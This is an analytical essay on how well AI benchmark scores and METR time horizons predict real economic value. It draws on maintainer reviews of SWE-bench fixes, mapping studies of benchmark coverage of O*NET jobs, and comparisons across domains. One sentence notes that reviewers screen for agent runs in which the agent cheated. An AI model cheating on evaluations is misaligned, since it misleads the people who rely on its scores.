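In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) argues that AI faces a "messiness tax" when it moves from benchmarks to real work. The tax may well reduce the length of task that AI can handle by a constant factor, which would lower the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Barak is sure that the tax is significant but not convinced that it affects the slope, and describes that question as open.

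Part of the case comes from another way of making the test stricter, which is to require a higher success rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 26 minutes at 80%, but the 80% horizons have doubled at about the same rate as the 50% ones. Barak adds that METR found broadly similar trends in other fields, and that the rapid growth in AI use suggests its abilities aren't confined to the lab.

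Later analyses also found the trend's slope more robust than its level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long METR's tasks take people. It found that a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could not test whether the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than the rest, a bias that could change the doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a separate set of unusual machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months. It estimated a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's figure.

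This is decent evidence that the slope holds across changes in strictness, timing and subject. It is much weaker evidence that the slope holds for messier tasks, because nearly all of these tasks are easy to grade automatically. METR wrote in 2025 that it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. It gave two reasons to worry about the rate: companies can train on tasks that are easy to score, and people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Tesla's self-driving, the only series in its comparison that didn't come from a benchmark, had a doubling time of about 20 months, far longer than the rest. But driving differs from office work in many other ways, so this does little to refute Barak.

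A proper refutation would follow successive AI systems on the same work for several years, score the work by both a benchmark's standard and an employer's, and find that *k* keeps rising. In March, METR (2026) published something close to this. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed fixes that five AI systems had written for SWE-bench problems. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and weren't told which fixes came from AI. METR then adjusted the scores for how often the maintainers rejected the human fixes.

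The automatic grader's scores were clearly higher than the maintainers' approval rate, by 24.2 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 2.7. It was unclear whether they also rose faster. METR estimated that the approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year when METR counted only systems that led the field on release, and was 15.5 without the adjustment for human fixes. In one of the three projects, approvals rose faster than automatic scores.

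When the results are converted to time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, which METR describes as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. At two doublings a year, a constant sevenfold overstatement would mean a delay of about 1.4 years. But the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times was more than 13 years wide, so the test could not have distinguished a constant gap from one that changes over time. That is the main reason the result doesn't count against Barak's view.

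In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. His main evidence is OpenAI's internal data on real research work, where the horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend or one well-known forecast implied. Data on actual work over time are the right kind of evidence, but four months is a short period. A horizon that doubles every six months grows by about 59% in that time, and one that doubles every year grows by 26%, so a few unusual projects could hide the difference between the two rates. The extrapolations may also have been too steep. A few more years of such data, alongside benchmark results for the same models, could settle whether the gap is widening.

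### From what AI can do to what gets done

A forecaster who gets AI's abilities right can still get its output wrong. Most jobs have several steps, and the steps that AI can't do limit the gain from those it can. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the working time in a job and does that part *λ* times as fast as a person. Barak, simplifying a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, gives a formula equivalent to

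speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/λ).

The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *a*), however large *λ* becomes. Automating half the work at most doubles output, and automating 90% of it increases output at most tenfold.

If a developer spends half the week fixing bugs and AI does this ten times as fast, the developer gets through about 1.8 times as much work. Doubling the AI's speed raises this only to 1.9 times. If the AI instead takes over another quarter of the week's work at the original tenfold speed, the figure rises to 3.1. So once AI is good at fixing bugs, we can learn little about output from further progress on bug-fixing benchmarks, because output now depends on meetings, reviews and decisions that few benchmarks include. This calculation assumes that the job needs all its steps in fixed proportions, but a firm might reorganise the work to need fewer meetings.

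Barak applies the same limit to whole industries. If software is 2% of the economy, automating all of it would raise GDP by at most about 2%. Automating all cognitive work, if it is 30% of the economy, would raise GDP by at most about 43%. AI could exceed these limits by making the remaining industries more productive, for instance through scientific discoveries.

The limit can also rise quickly. Barak considers a case in which the share of tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, so each doubling of the time horizon halves the share that AI can't do. With a six-month doubling time, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to 31 out of 32 in two years, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 2 to 32. With a twelve-month doubling time, the same change would take four years. Barak calls the assumption extremely aggressive. It leaves out the time firms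 take to adopt AI, and the share of automated tasks has historically grown slowly and steadily.

Value can also arrive suddenly within a single job. If a client needs work that meets all ten criteria in a rubric, and AI meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 65% but it meets all ten only 0.65¹⁰ = 1.3% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it meets all ten 60% of the time.

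Suppose the average score rises from 65 to 95 at ten points a year. The share of usable jobs goes from 1.3% to 5.6%, then 20%, then 60%. For most of this period, the benchmark makes AI look far more useful than it is. But a sceptic who tracks only usable jobs and extends a straight line from the first year's improvement would underestimate later progress, predicting about 14% at the end, less than a quarter of the true figure.

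The jump is this sharp only if the criteria are independent, and failures often cluster. METR found that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This result is about whole tasks rather than the criteria within one, but it suggests that a model can reliably do some jobs and not others. If AI always met all ten criteria or none, a score of 65% would mean that 65% of jobs were usable, and there would be no jump. The threshold also matters less when mistakes are quick to fix. If a person can fix the one missing item in ten minutes, work that meets nine of the ten criteria is already quite useful.

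### Do the scores have units?

All these calculations subtract or divide scores, but some critics object that most benchmark scores can't be meaningfully subtracted or divided. A typical score is the percentage of tasks that a model solves, so the meaning of a ten-point gain depends on which tasks the benchmark's builder included. If 30 out of 100 bug fixes depend on the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 30 points at once. Scores can still show that one model is better than another, but whether progress appears to speed up or slow down on the chart may depend as much on the builder's choice of tasks as on AI.

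An extra hour of human work doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, so time horizons can mislead even though hours are a real unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the relationship between task length and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the acceleration that METR noticed in 2024.

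Whether a gap is constant can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the share of AI's fixes that pass the automatic tests goes from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% in successive years, and maintainers always accept half of the passing fixes. The share they accept then goes from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%. The ratio between the two shares stays the same, but approvals rise half as fast in percentage points, so the gap widens from 10 points to 40. The slower rise in approvals in METR's study could have the same explanation, with maintainers rejecting a constant share of passing fixes every year.

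Measuring the delay in calendar time avoids this ambiguity. In the example, approvals reach 20% one year after the test scores did, and 40% two years after. The delay is growing, and it would grow on any other scale that kept the results in the same order. When time horizons grow exponentially, however, a constant ratio does produce a constant delay. The covariance formula is also easy to interpret if *p* is the share of tasks that AI completes, because the weighted average is then a share of the value of all work.

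Both remedies require the two sides of the comparison to be measured on the same scale. Test scores and maintainers' approvals for the same bugs meet that condition. An hour of self-contained coding and an hour of managing a team may not, because nobody has shown that coding and management tasks that take people the same time are equally hard for AI.

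## Mapping studies: which jobs and tasks benchmarks cover

The covariance formula requires a value of *r* for each kind of work, which means matching existing benchmark tasks to jobs. Two 2026 studies did this for the United States, and their findings seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on computing and neglect management and law, which account for a lot of total pay. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, found that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks from occupations with high total wages.

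### From a benchmark task to a job

Both studies use the same basic method. A language model reads each of thousands of tasks together with a list of O*NET categories and picks every category that fits. If the task is a report of a program that crashes when a user types a date in the wrong format, the model should choose the computing job family and the activity "working with computers". The researchers ask people to check a sample of the labels and count the tasks in each category. They can then compare a category's share of benchmark tasks with its share of employment or wages.

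Earlier attempts were less direct. Tolan and colleagues (2021) linked jobs to AI benchmarks through a list of cognitive abilities. An image-recognition benchmark, for instance, would be linked to jobs that rely on visual processing. Many benchmarks now resemble work closely enough that researchers can link them to jobs directly.

Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They included only benchmarks in which an AI system acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser and at least some tasks resemble real work. Because some benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, the researchers used GPT-5 to label a sample of 10,288. They drew the sample in small batches from each benchmark until new batches added few new categories.

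The sampling affects the result. Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, account for two-thirds of the tasks in the full set but only 14% of those in the sample. If the full set were counted, WebShop's online shopping tasks alone would make up 17% of all benchmark effort. The sample includes nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index and 300 from SWE-bench, and neither number reflects how much attention forecasters give those benchmarks.

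Two people checked the model's labels on 90 randomly chosen tasks. Their agreement with the model was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. An appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreement was 92% and 93%. Many of the disagreements concerned vaguely worded tasks. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

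An error rate of about 9% matters little for a large category but a lot for a small one. Wang and colleagues calculate their shares from 19,179 examples, presumably counting a task twice if it fits two job families. If 9% of those labels are wrong, there are about 1,700 mistakes, while management has only about 270 examples. Management's true share could easily be twice the published one, but it could be large only if most of the mistakes were management examples labeled as something else.

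When GPT-5 misclassifies the activities in benchmark tasks, it may lean towards generic ones that many occupations share. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared a national survey of workers with measures that other researchers had built from chat logs. The chat-log measures tended to put too many conversations into these generic activities. If GPT-5 did the same with benchmark tasks, it would exaggerate the weight of categories like "getting information".

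### Computing and the rest

Wang and colleagues estimate that computing and mathematical occupations make up 7.6% of US employment, and they describe benchmark effort as "overwhelmingly concentrated" there, mainly on programming. If half of the examples were computing tasks, *r* by head count would be 50/7.6, or about 6.6. The 7.6% looks high, because it implies that other computing staff outnumber software developers by about six to one. If the true share were lower, computing would be even more over-represented.

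Management has 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%. General and operations managers, just one of the management occupations, make up about 2% of US employees. Management's *r* is therefore below 0.7 by head count, because other managers add to its share of employment. It would be lower still by total wages, because managers are well paid.

Most of the work in these fields is digital, so physical work doesn't explain why benchmarks neglect them. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each O*NET task as digital or physical, and it labelled 88% of management work as digital, 71% of work in architecture and engineering, and 70% of legal work. Benchmarks also neglect personal care, which is badly paid and mostly physical. The study included only two benchmarks of physical work, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about their results for such work.

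Among work activities, benchmark tasks cluster around getting information and working with computers. Few involve interacting with other people, although that is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues stress that the two favoured activities together account for less than 5% of employment, weighted by how important each activity is to each job, but their own figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%. Either total is about average for two activities, because O*NET has 41 and an equal share for two would be 4.9%. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that benchmarks focus on unusually unimportant activities.

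Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", the preference for work that is easy to specify and check. The pattern fits, but they inferred this cause from the result without measuring how convenient any kind of work is to test. Other causes would produce much the same pattern. Benchmark builders are usually programmers, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to want better coding. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better software engineering could speed up other kinds of work, which is a good reason to test it heavily.

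### Mercor's map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) examines which O*NET tasks 29 benchmarks cover. A language model matches each benchmark prompt to any number of O*NET tasks, and a task counts as covered if it has at least five prompts. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered, which is true of 208 of 923 occupations, or 22.5%.

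The table compares job families with that average. The last column is a family's share of covered occupations divided by its share of all occupations, which is a version of *r* that treats all occupations as equally valuable.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share covered | Ratio to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and maths | 29 of 36 | 81% | 3.6 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% | 3.2 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% | 3.1 |
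| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% | 1.8 |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% | 1.7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% | 1.5 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% | 0.6 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% | 0.6 |
| The ten least covered families together | 15 of 382 | 4% | 0.2 |

The last row includes construction, food preparation and transport, and six of its ten families have no covered occupations. Excluding all ten raises the average to 36% across the other twelve and lowers computing's ratio from 3.6 to 2.3. So a good part of computing's lead in this table comes from comparing it with manual work, which tests of computer-based AI systems were unlikely to include.

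Mercor reports that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. Some of those hours are manual work, so the figure doesn't mean that benchmarks miss 90% of the work a language model might take over.

### Converting tasks into hours

O*NET has no record of how long people spend on each task. Mercor took its estimates from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, who calculate

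hours per day on a task = times per day × hours each time.

O*NET surveys workers on how often they do each task. To estimate how long each task takes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs of tasks from the same occupation and asked which takes longer. They combined the answers into a ranking, then looked for durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour working day.

Suppose an office worker spends a seven-hour day taking seven phone calls and writing one report. If each call lasts 15 minutes, the calls take 1.75 hours and the report takes 5.25. If each call lasts half an hour, the calls and the report take 3.5 hours each. Both solutions fit a ranking in which a report takes longer than a call. Real occupations have many more tasks, which narrows the range considerably. On average, the most different solution that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found was 1.5 hours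 away from the published one, by a measure that combines the differences across all tasks. But in 64% of occupations, they found no solution that met all the conditions and had to drop part of the ranking.

They also had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank their own tasks by how long they take. The model-based ranking agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. This supports the order of the tasks, but nobody was timed at work, so the estimated hours are much less certain.

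Weighting tasks by the time they take can greatly change which jobs look most exposed to AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues looked at "exposed" tasks, meaning those on which AI could save workers a lot of time. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take only 16% of the working day. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are highly exposed, and they take 89% of the time. When the researchers weighted tasks by time, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped off the list. Most of those were clerical or customer service jobs, and their replacements included analytical jobs such as economist and statistician.

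We also need time shares to estimate what employers pay for a single task, which is the occupation's wage bill times the task's share of working time. In Mercor's map, the covered tasks are 4.9% of all tasks but take up to 10% of working hours. The average covered task therefore accounts for up to about twice as much labour as the average task, because it takes longer, more people do it, or both.

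### Does coverage follow the money?

Mercor tested this with a logistic regression, a standard way to model a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is whether an O*NET task has at least five prompts, and the model has the form

log-odds of coverage = a + b × (1 if exposed to AI, otherwise 0) + c × log(occupation's wage bill).

Controlling for exposure matters because a large wage bill might otherwise only indicate office work. If *c* is positive, tasks in occupations with larger wage bills are more likely to be covered than equally exposed tasks elsewhere. With an invented *c* of 0.5, a tenfold increase in the wage bill would roughly triple the odds of coverage, which could raise the probability from 4% to 12%.

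Mercor found that benchmark coverage rises with the wage bill, and concluded that AI researchers are focusing on the largest labour markets first. It gives the example of law, where benchmarks heavily cover lawyers' AI-exposed tasks but barely cover the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about equally exposed.

The convenience explanation doesn't fit this example well. If benchmark builders simply chose the work that is easiest to test, they would have started with legal secretaries rather than lawyers. Much of what legal secretaries do, such as preparing routine correspondence, is probably easier to specify and check than a lawyer's advice to a client.

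The regression is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Mercor chose benchmarks partly for their economic value. Selecting occupations by total wages, as GDPval does, automatically raises *c*. The result may therefore apply less to benchmarks in general than to recent ones designed to cover valuable work. The labelling could also raise *c*, because a language model may assign a prompt about drafting a contract to lawyers more readily than to the secretaries who prepare the same document.

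Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps, because each occupation that benchmarks don't cover is a possible sale. It says it connects experts to AI labs and measures AI with its own APEX benchmarks, which are part of the map. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported that the company hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

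Several of Mercor's choices make coverage look lower. It capped the number of benchmarks per job family, mainly because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research. It left out saturated benchmarks, which hides some tasks AI already does well. Any benchmark missing from its list of 29 can only lower the measured coverage. Mercor acknowledges all of this, calls the results provisional, and says the size of the bias is hard to bound. The 90% is best read as an upper estimate of the uncovered share, at least for anyone who also wants to count saturated benchmarks.

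### How law can be both neglected and well covered

Law has 0.3% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' study, but it is among the best-covered job families in Mercor's map. Management has an *r* below 0.7 in the first and a ratio of 1.7 in the second. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measure how many benchmark tasks a field has, while Mercor measures whether it has more than a handful.

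If a set of benchmarks had ten tasks for each of the 100 occupations with the largest wage bills, plus another 9,000 for software developers, Mercor's method would show that coverage follows wages closely, because all the big occupations would pass the threshold of five. Wang and colleagues' method would show that about 90% of the same tasks are programming. Both descriptions would be correct. Real benchmarks seem to follow a similar but less tidy pattern, and Mercor's cap on software benchmarks widens the difference between the studies.

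Which result matters depends on how a forecaster uses the scores. A forecaster who averages all available scores, or follows the most prominent benchmarks, will mostly track AI's progress in programming, so the number of tasks matters most. If the forecaster instead reweights scores by value, each field needs only enough tasks to estimate *p*. Mercor's yes-or-no measure is more relevant for that purpose, although five prompts would give a very rough estimate.

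Neither study gives much support to VALUE. Computing is over-represented in both, and software developers have the highest pay per person of the five occupations in the earlier table. Benchmarks under-represent management, which has a very large total wage bill, but also personal care, where pay is low. By pay per worker, benchmarks seem to lean towards valuable work. By total wages, the answer depends on whether we compare job families, where management is a large exception, or occupations, where Mercor finds a positive relationship.

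### Work that O*NET leaves out

Mapping studies can only find gaps in benchmark coverage of work that O*NET lists. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) tested the list itself. This Stanford project shares an author, Diyi Yang, with the study of 43 benchmarks but has a different lead author. The researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations about what they do at work and condensed 2,726 task descriptions into 202 standard statements. Another 318 workers then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

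According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), 79 of the 202 statements had no equivalent in O*NET and 58 revised an existing entry. The interviews matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O*NET lists for the six occupations. The new list, TaskNet, covered 89% of the tasks described by workers whose interviews had not been used to build it, while O*NET covered 79%. The gap was smaller on employers' job postings, where TaskNet covered 72.5% and O*NET 70.2%, perhaps because postings are closer to official job descriptions than to what people end up doing.

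So O*NET misses perhaps a fifth of what workers say they do, at least in these occupations. If benchmarks cover 10% of the hours on O*NET's list and none of the missing work, and if the missing tasks take an average amount of time, true coverage is about 8%. This hardly changes Mercor's conclusion. It would matter more if the missing tasks were of a particular kind, such as informal coordination, because mapping studies would then underestimate the work that critics say benchmarks neglect.

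Some of the missing tasks are new. EconoTimes reports that Mercor attributed five of the new or altered tasks to the spread of AI, including evaluating AI systems and reviewing AI-generated legal material. O*NET may take a while to add the missing tasks. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* notes that O*NET analysts accepted all 202 statements during the study, but that the public database doesn't necessarily contain them yet.

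### Benchmark effort and ease of testing

A count of benchmark tasks shows where people have put effort, which is only indirect evidence of what is easy to test. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings working paper, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) examined more directly which tasks are easy to test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the materials and software that a practical exam would need for each of 2,058 core O*NET tasks from business and finance, computing and maths, and management. They then kept only the tasks that could be tested remotely with text and data and without software tools.

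Of the tasks, 149 (7.2%) met these conditions. The share was 9.8% in business and finance, 6.9% in management, and 3.9% in computing and maths. By this standard, computing and maths is the hardest of the three fields to test, even though it has the most benchmarks.

How easy a task is to benchmark depends on the kind of test someone is prepared to build. Many computing tasks require somewhere to run code, which this exam format ruled out and SWE-bench provides. Business tasks are easier to benchmark than programming with pen-and-paper exams, but programming is probably easier when the test can run software, because many projects already come with automatic tests. A study that tried to explain benchmark effort by ease of testing would have to specify the test format.

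The Brookings paper's larger proposal is to have AI systems write the benchmarks. One model writes an exam for each task, along with invented materials, an answer key and a program that scores the answers, and then other models take the exam. This could fill the gaps in Mercor's map cheaply if the exams are good. Of the exams written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83% passed automatic checks, compared with 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% for OpenAI's o3. One rejected exam was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it asked candidates to report whether their own program had passed.

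An exam can also pass every check and still have little to do with the job. One management task is to evaluate the performance of accounting staff and recommend promotions or dismissals. The models averaged 79.9%, making it one of the easiest tasks in the set. But the models had never worked with the staff, and a program marked their recommendations against an answer key that a language model had written. A mapping study would count this exam as coverage of managing people.

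Models released in 2024 scored 40.5% on average, and those released in 2025 scored 66.5%. But GPT-4o, one of the older models, failed to submit a valid answer 49% of the time, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it, compared with 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the 26-point gain therefore comes from models getting better at submitting work in the right format, which is useful but isn't an improvement in accounting.

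### Labels that hide what a task tests

A benchmark can also nominally cover a category of work while testing only a small part of it. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, argue that the usual labels are either too broad or too narrow. A good score on a "legal" or "healthcare" benchmark may reflect only one or two of the field's many activities, while labels like "summarisation" or "retrieval" are too narrow because they describe tasks that don't make up anyone's whole job.

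They propose a set of labels in between. Starting from O*NET's task statements for knowledge work, they removed references to particular professions, grouped similar statements by computer, and had a panel of experts settle on 18 activities. They then assigned 12,464 statements to these activities. The largest are analysis, with 1,732 statements, and administration, with 1,517. About a fifth of the statements fall under coordination, representing a client or organisation, advising and teaching, which usually involve other people. These are counts of statements, so they don't measure the time or money spent on each activity.

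For each activity, Hua and colleagues list the tasks that benchmarks commonly use as a substitute. For instance, benchmarks often test scheduling instead of coordination, and finding a document instead of investigation. But an investigator also has to decide which evidence matters, reconstruct what happened, and keep a record that others can follow. If a language model labels a document search as investigation, the map shows investigation as covered when very little of it is. Mercor would count the task as covered if it had five such prompts.

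The covariance formula needs both *r*, how over-represented each kind of work is in benchmarks, and *p*, how well AI does that work. Even a perfect map would give only *r*. AI may be competent at tasks that nobody has benchmarked, and it fails at many tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A model that can draft a contract for a lawyer can probably also prepare a court clerk's paperwork, in which case the lack of benchmarks for clerks would cause little forecasting error.

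## Comparisons: the same models on easily graded and hard-to-grade work

Forecasters can't learn how well AI does the work that benchmarks leave out by counting benchmark tasks. Studies that keep the AI models the same and change either the grader or the work provide better evidence. When researchers grade the same work with both automatic tests and human judgment, the difference between the results directly measures SCORE. Giving the same models different kinds of work can also provide evidence on PROGRESS, though the kinds of work usually differ in several ways.

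### A pilot with 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, piloted this double grading on 18 issues (bug reports or feature requests) from two large open-source projects. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. All 18 came from METR's experiment on whether AI speeds up experienced developers, and each took the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the same issues without seeing the human-written tests.

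The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 points at 95% confidence). METR's staff also read 15 of its submissions and judged that all of them needed substantial extra work before the projects could have accepted them. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests. Of the four that had passed, none included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core of the task wrong.

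Four passing submissions is a very small sample. Even if the projects would accept half of all passing fixes, they would reject four in a row one time in 16. The faults were also fairly quick to repair. METR guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each passing submission acceptable, about a third of the time a maintainer takes to do the whole job.

The pilot is more informative than its size suggests because the model's test results were in line with its usual performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's usual tasks, so a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what one would expect. Under automated tests, these issues were no harder than benchmark tasks of similar length, and the model did so much worse in the manual review because the standard had changed. METR points out that this standard was strict, since large projects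 with hundreds of contributors care more about documentation and formatting than most software teams do.

### Four maintainers and 296 fixes

In METR's March 2026 study, four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed the models' work instead of METR's own staff. They reviewed 296 fixes that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed unfair tests. Of the 296 fixes, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

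METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the other 31 fixes, all of which had failed the tests. These fixes covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found an acceptable fix for only one issue, so the tests seldom rejected good work.

Maintainers can disagree about what is acceptable, so some rejections are a matter of taste. To measure this, METR included 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that maintainers accept its work half as often as they accept the human fixes.

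The table shows how far the automatic scores exceeded the maintainers' approval rate, and how much faster the automatic scores rose. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Gap in level (points) | Gap in growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led on release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
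| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap in level is about nine times its standard error and appears in every row. The standard errors don't include the uncertainty in the human baseline, which rests on only 47 fixes and could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Using METR's averages, the gap would shrink to about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and widen to about 30 with one of 81%, so the automatic scores would still be clearly too high.

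The gap in growth is much less certain. The unadjusted figure has a built-in bias, though it looks convincing. If maintainers reject a third of good fixes, even a perfect AI would level off at 68% approval while its test score went on to 100%. With the adjustment, the difference is less than twice its standard error. It also depends heavily on GPT-5, which was the only one of the five models not to lead the field on release and wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models. Leaving out GPT-5 more than halves the difference and raises the standard error to 12.1 points. The result is then compatible with approval rising anywhere from 28 points a year more slowly than test scores to 20 points a year faster. The differences for the two projects with separate figures in the table have opposite signs.

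The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes show some progress that the approval rate does not reflect. They accepted barely more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in many fixes that would previously have failed the tests, the worst problem was now poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks that feedback or more careful instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The 24 points therefore measure how much test scores overstate the share of fixes that are acceptable at the first attempt, not how useful a model is to someone who reviews its work and sends it back. The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, which made their job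 harder, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

Roughly half the passing fixes in the March study were acceptable after the adjustment, compared with none in the pilot. This difference doesn't measure progress between the two studies, because the human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines in the March study and more than 500 in the pilot. The newest model in the March study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

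### How METR measures a time horizon

Regrading works only where people have already written automatic tests. To compare different kinds of work, researchers need a common scale, and METR's time horizon is the main candidate.

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The curve that METR fits to the results can be written as

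log-odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon / task length).

The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so each doubling of task length nearly halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. This β also implies that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as the original version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported.

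The method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, which isn't true of all work. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of benchmark questions about videos under two minutes long, and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A longer video takes more time to watch, but the questions about it may be no harder.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with how much a job paid, so price is not a good substitute for length either. This is weak evidence against VALUE, at least within programming, because o1's successes were not confined to low-paying jobs.

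### Messier tasks

METR's 2025 paper also used the ratings on 16 factors to test whether messiness affects performance, and found that the models did much worse on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of how people use the time-horizon chart, emphasizes this result, noting that no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. If messier tasks also tend to be longer, a simple comparison of the two halves will overstate the effect of messiness, because some of the failures are due to length.

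The trend gives more support to extrapolating from benchmarks. METR found that success rates rose at similar speeds on the cleaner and messier halves of its tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Messiness therefore seems to lower success rates by a constant amount.

But even the messier half of the tasks was less messy than most jobs. An agent might have incomplete information or little room for error, but its work could still be graded automatically, and no colleague would change the goal halfway through. The ratings therefore show that moderate messiness didn't slow progress, but forecasters have to guess whether the same holds for managing a team.

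### Comparing subjects

In a July 2025 study, METR looked at other domains to see whether software was unusual. Its researchers ran no new tests. They took published scores on existing benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks would take people. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, they assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

Software was fairly typical of intellectual work that is easy to grade. Horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming ranged from about 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Visual computer use was the exception among office skills, with a steady 40- to 100-fold gap.

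This is the clearest example so far of a large constant discount, but the measurement is rough. For OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR based the task lengths on the duration of human demonstrations and had no data to estimate β. METR also improvised some of the other human times. For one maths benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted a sample of the questions himself.

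The short horizons may also have little to do with grading. OSWorld reports that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that can't click the right button will fail at a two-minute task that requires almost no thought. Better vision or mouse-control software could quickly close much of that gap, but neither would help with a task whose purpose is unclear. METR doubted that clicking fully explained the short horizons, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page directly.

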